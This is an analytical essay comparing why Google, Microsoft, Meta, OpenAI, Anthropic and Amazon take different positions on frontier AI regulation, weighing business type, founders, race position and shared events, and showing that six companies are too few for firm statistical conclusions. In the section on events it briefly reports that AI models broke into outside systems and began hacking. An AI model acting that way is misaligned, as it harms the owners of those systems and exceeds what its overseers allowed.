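Google and Microsoft are similar enough for a nearly controlled comparison. Both earn most of their money outside AI models, run large clouds, put models into office software and have stakes in a pure AI developer. These similarities cannot explain why their policy positions differ. In 2023 Microsoft called for licensing while Google did not want a new AI regulator, and in 2026 each signed an agreement that the other did not.

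Although both companies are diversified, specific differences between their businesses may still explain some of their disagreements. In 2023 Microsoft relied on OpenAI's models, so a licence for developers would have applied first to its partner, while Google would have needed one for Gemini. The data-centre licences Microsoft proposed would have affected it more directly. Microsoft's government customers in Europe may also have encouraged it to sign the Paris Call, but Amazon has such customers too and did not sign. Smith has argued on and off for some form of AI licensing or approval for more than three years, and his personal conviction may also have played a part.

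### Counting positions, letters and words

Pielemeier and colleagues sorted the positions of all six companies except Amazon under three headings: the pace of development, disclosure and audits, and collective action. They summarised each position in words and gave no scores. In their comparison, positions on the power to block a release did not divide by type of company. Anthropic and Microsoft were in favour, Meta was against and OpenAI stated no position.

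The two groups differ more clearly on whistleblowers. Both firms that mainly sell models ask for compulsory protections across the industry, while the summaries for the three diversified firms mention none. The Markup noticed the same difference in the companies' letters on SB 1047. The two model sellers also support independent audits more firmly than the others do. However, the sources are uneven, since Microsoft's position comes mainly from its 2023 blueprint, and a newer paper might show a smaller difference.

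Reporters have produced most of the numbers for New York. San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators on the original RAISE Act, 73 of them in support. It also found that the provisions transplanted into the amended Act from California's SB 53 matched that bill's text by about 95%. It attributes the match to a lobbying campaign in both states, but the match proves only where the wording came from, not who asked for it. Lapowsky's sources thought that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC wanted, and that the association had preferred some of the original language. Neither the letter count nor the text comparison sorts companies by type of business, so they cannot test the predictions.

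Foster's study of corporate lobbying has the opposite weakness, because it covers thousands of companies but cannot isolate lobbying on frontier rules. A better test would code the requests that many companies, including small developers and software firms, made in submissions on the same AI bills, then compare those requests with the companies' sources of revenue.

### Four other explanations

A company's place in the race could matter more than its other businesses, but this theory can't explain much until someone specifies which kinds of rules help a leader. A leader might welcome costly rules because it can afford them, or fear them because they hold it back while others catch up. Zuckerberg's complaint about a month's delay is what one would expect from someone who thinks speed still decides the outcome. Anthropic asked for a slowdown when its models were strong enough to alarm Washington,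 while OpenAI opposed SB 1047 when its own were among the strongest in the world.

A company also has a simpler motive to accept a law that requires only what it already does, because complying takes little extra effort. Anthropic made almost this argument in its letter on SB 53. This explains why no large developer fought the bill in its own name, but not why only Anthropic registered support, since the letter lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar practices. The law did add some work, though. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote in July 2025 that no major developer was then publishing risk assessments of models it used internally, and the final law still requires developers to give the state summaries of such assessments.

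Leaders' beliefs fit several of the awkward cases. Amodei thinks that frontier models may soon be very dangerous, Zuckerberg thinks that the larger risk is concentrating them in a few hands, and each company's position follows from its leader's view. Beliefs can also explain why Hassabis wanted more than Google's policy staff did. But this explanation risks being circular, because outsiders know these beliefs mostly from the same essays that set out the policies. A chief executive may also come to believe what suits the company. Evidence from before the company had a stake, such as Suleyman's calls for outside oversight before he joined Microsoft, would be stronger.

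Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a founder or co-founder as chief executive, while Pichai, Nadella and Jassy all took over from someone else. Sorting the six companies this way matches the empty cells better than sorting them by business. Of the seven cells for each company, Meta has no public position in two, and OpenAI and Anthropic have one in every cell. Google has no public position in three, Microsoft in four and Amazon in all seven. Meta fits this grouping, though it was the exception among diversified firms. A founder who controls a company, as Zuckerberg does, can publish a manifesto without first clearing it with the people who run the cloud business.

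Events also influenced all of these firms at the same time. The Commerce Department's intervention in June, the models that broke into outside systems and what Basu calls the most alarming run of safety failures so far came before nearly all the proposals and signatures of 2026. On the day of the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking. Such events probably did more than any change in Google's finances to move it from opposing a new regulator to designing one. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose finances are very different, were revising their own plans in the same weeks.

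### Why six companies are too few

If a company's type of business made no difference to how often it takes a public position, the two pure developers would still be the most outspoken of the six companies one time in 15, or about 7%, because six companies form 15 possible pairs. Researchers usually want a chance of 5% or less before they treat a pattern as more than luck, so even a perfect split between the two pure developers and the four diversified firms falls short. The split by founders, with three companies on each side, has 20 possible arrangements and reaches exactly 5%. But that split was chosen after looking at the table, so luck is a more likely explanation than the 5% figure suggests.

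Looking at more bills would not solve the problem, because the same few people in each company decide its position on all of them. Seven rows give more detail about the companies, but there are still only six companies. A more elaborate calculation would not help either. Explaining the positions by type of business, place in the race, safety practices, founders and antitrust exposure means fitting five factors and an average to six companies, which is enough to reproduce almost any set of positions exactly, including made-up ones.

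The factors are also hard to separate, because both pure developers are close to the frontier, have published safety practices and are led by a co-founder. Adding Mistral and Cohere would raise the number of possible arrangements from 15 to 70, enough for a perfect split to be significant at the 5% level. But Mistral is French and Cohere is Canadian, so a difference between them and the American firms might come from their governments.

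### One company at two dates

Following one company over time keeps many of these factors constant. Microsoft had much the same businesses in 2023, when it asked for licences, in 2024, when it joined investors in urging restraint, and in October 2026, when Smith raised the idea of government approval of models. Its mix of revenue did not change enough to explain two changes of position in three years. Politics probably mattered more, with Congress considering licences in 2023 and a presidential election under way in 2024.

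The comparison works only if the question stays the same. A company's answers over time about preemption or a power to block releases can show whether its views changed, but its positions on three bills with different duties cannot, as OpenAI's record illustrates. A researcher also has to account for events that affected every firm, for example by comparing how far each group moved. If diversified firms and pure developers both moved three points towards regulation in 2026 on some agreed scale, their different businesses did not affect the movement, even if one group started higher.

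The most informative cases will be companies whose business changes while their leaders stay. Google Cloud earns many times what it did in 2023, so if the business explanation is right, duties on cloud hosts should concern Google more now than they did then. OpenAI has begun to sell advertisements. If those become a large share of its revenue, the same explanation implies that OpenAI will take fewer public positions and leave more of its opposition to trade associations.

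Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026 and now has much more to lose in a lawsuit, which should make it warier of open-ended liability. Twelve days after it priced its shares, Amodei was still suggesting that the government be able to block training and releases. That is mild evidence that the company's position reflects conviction more than business interest, though its new shareholders had had little time to object.
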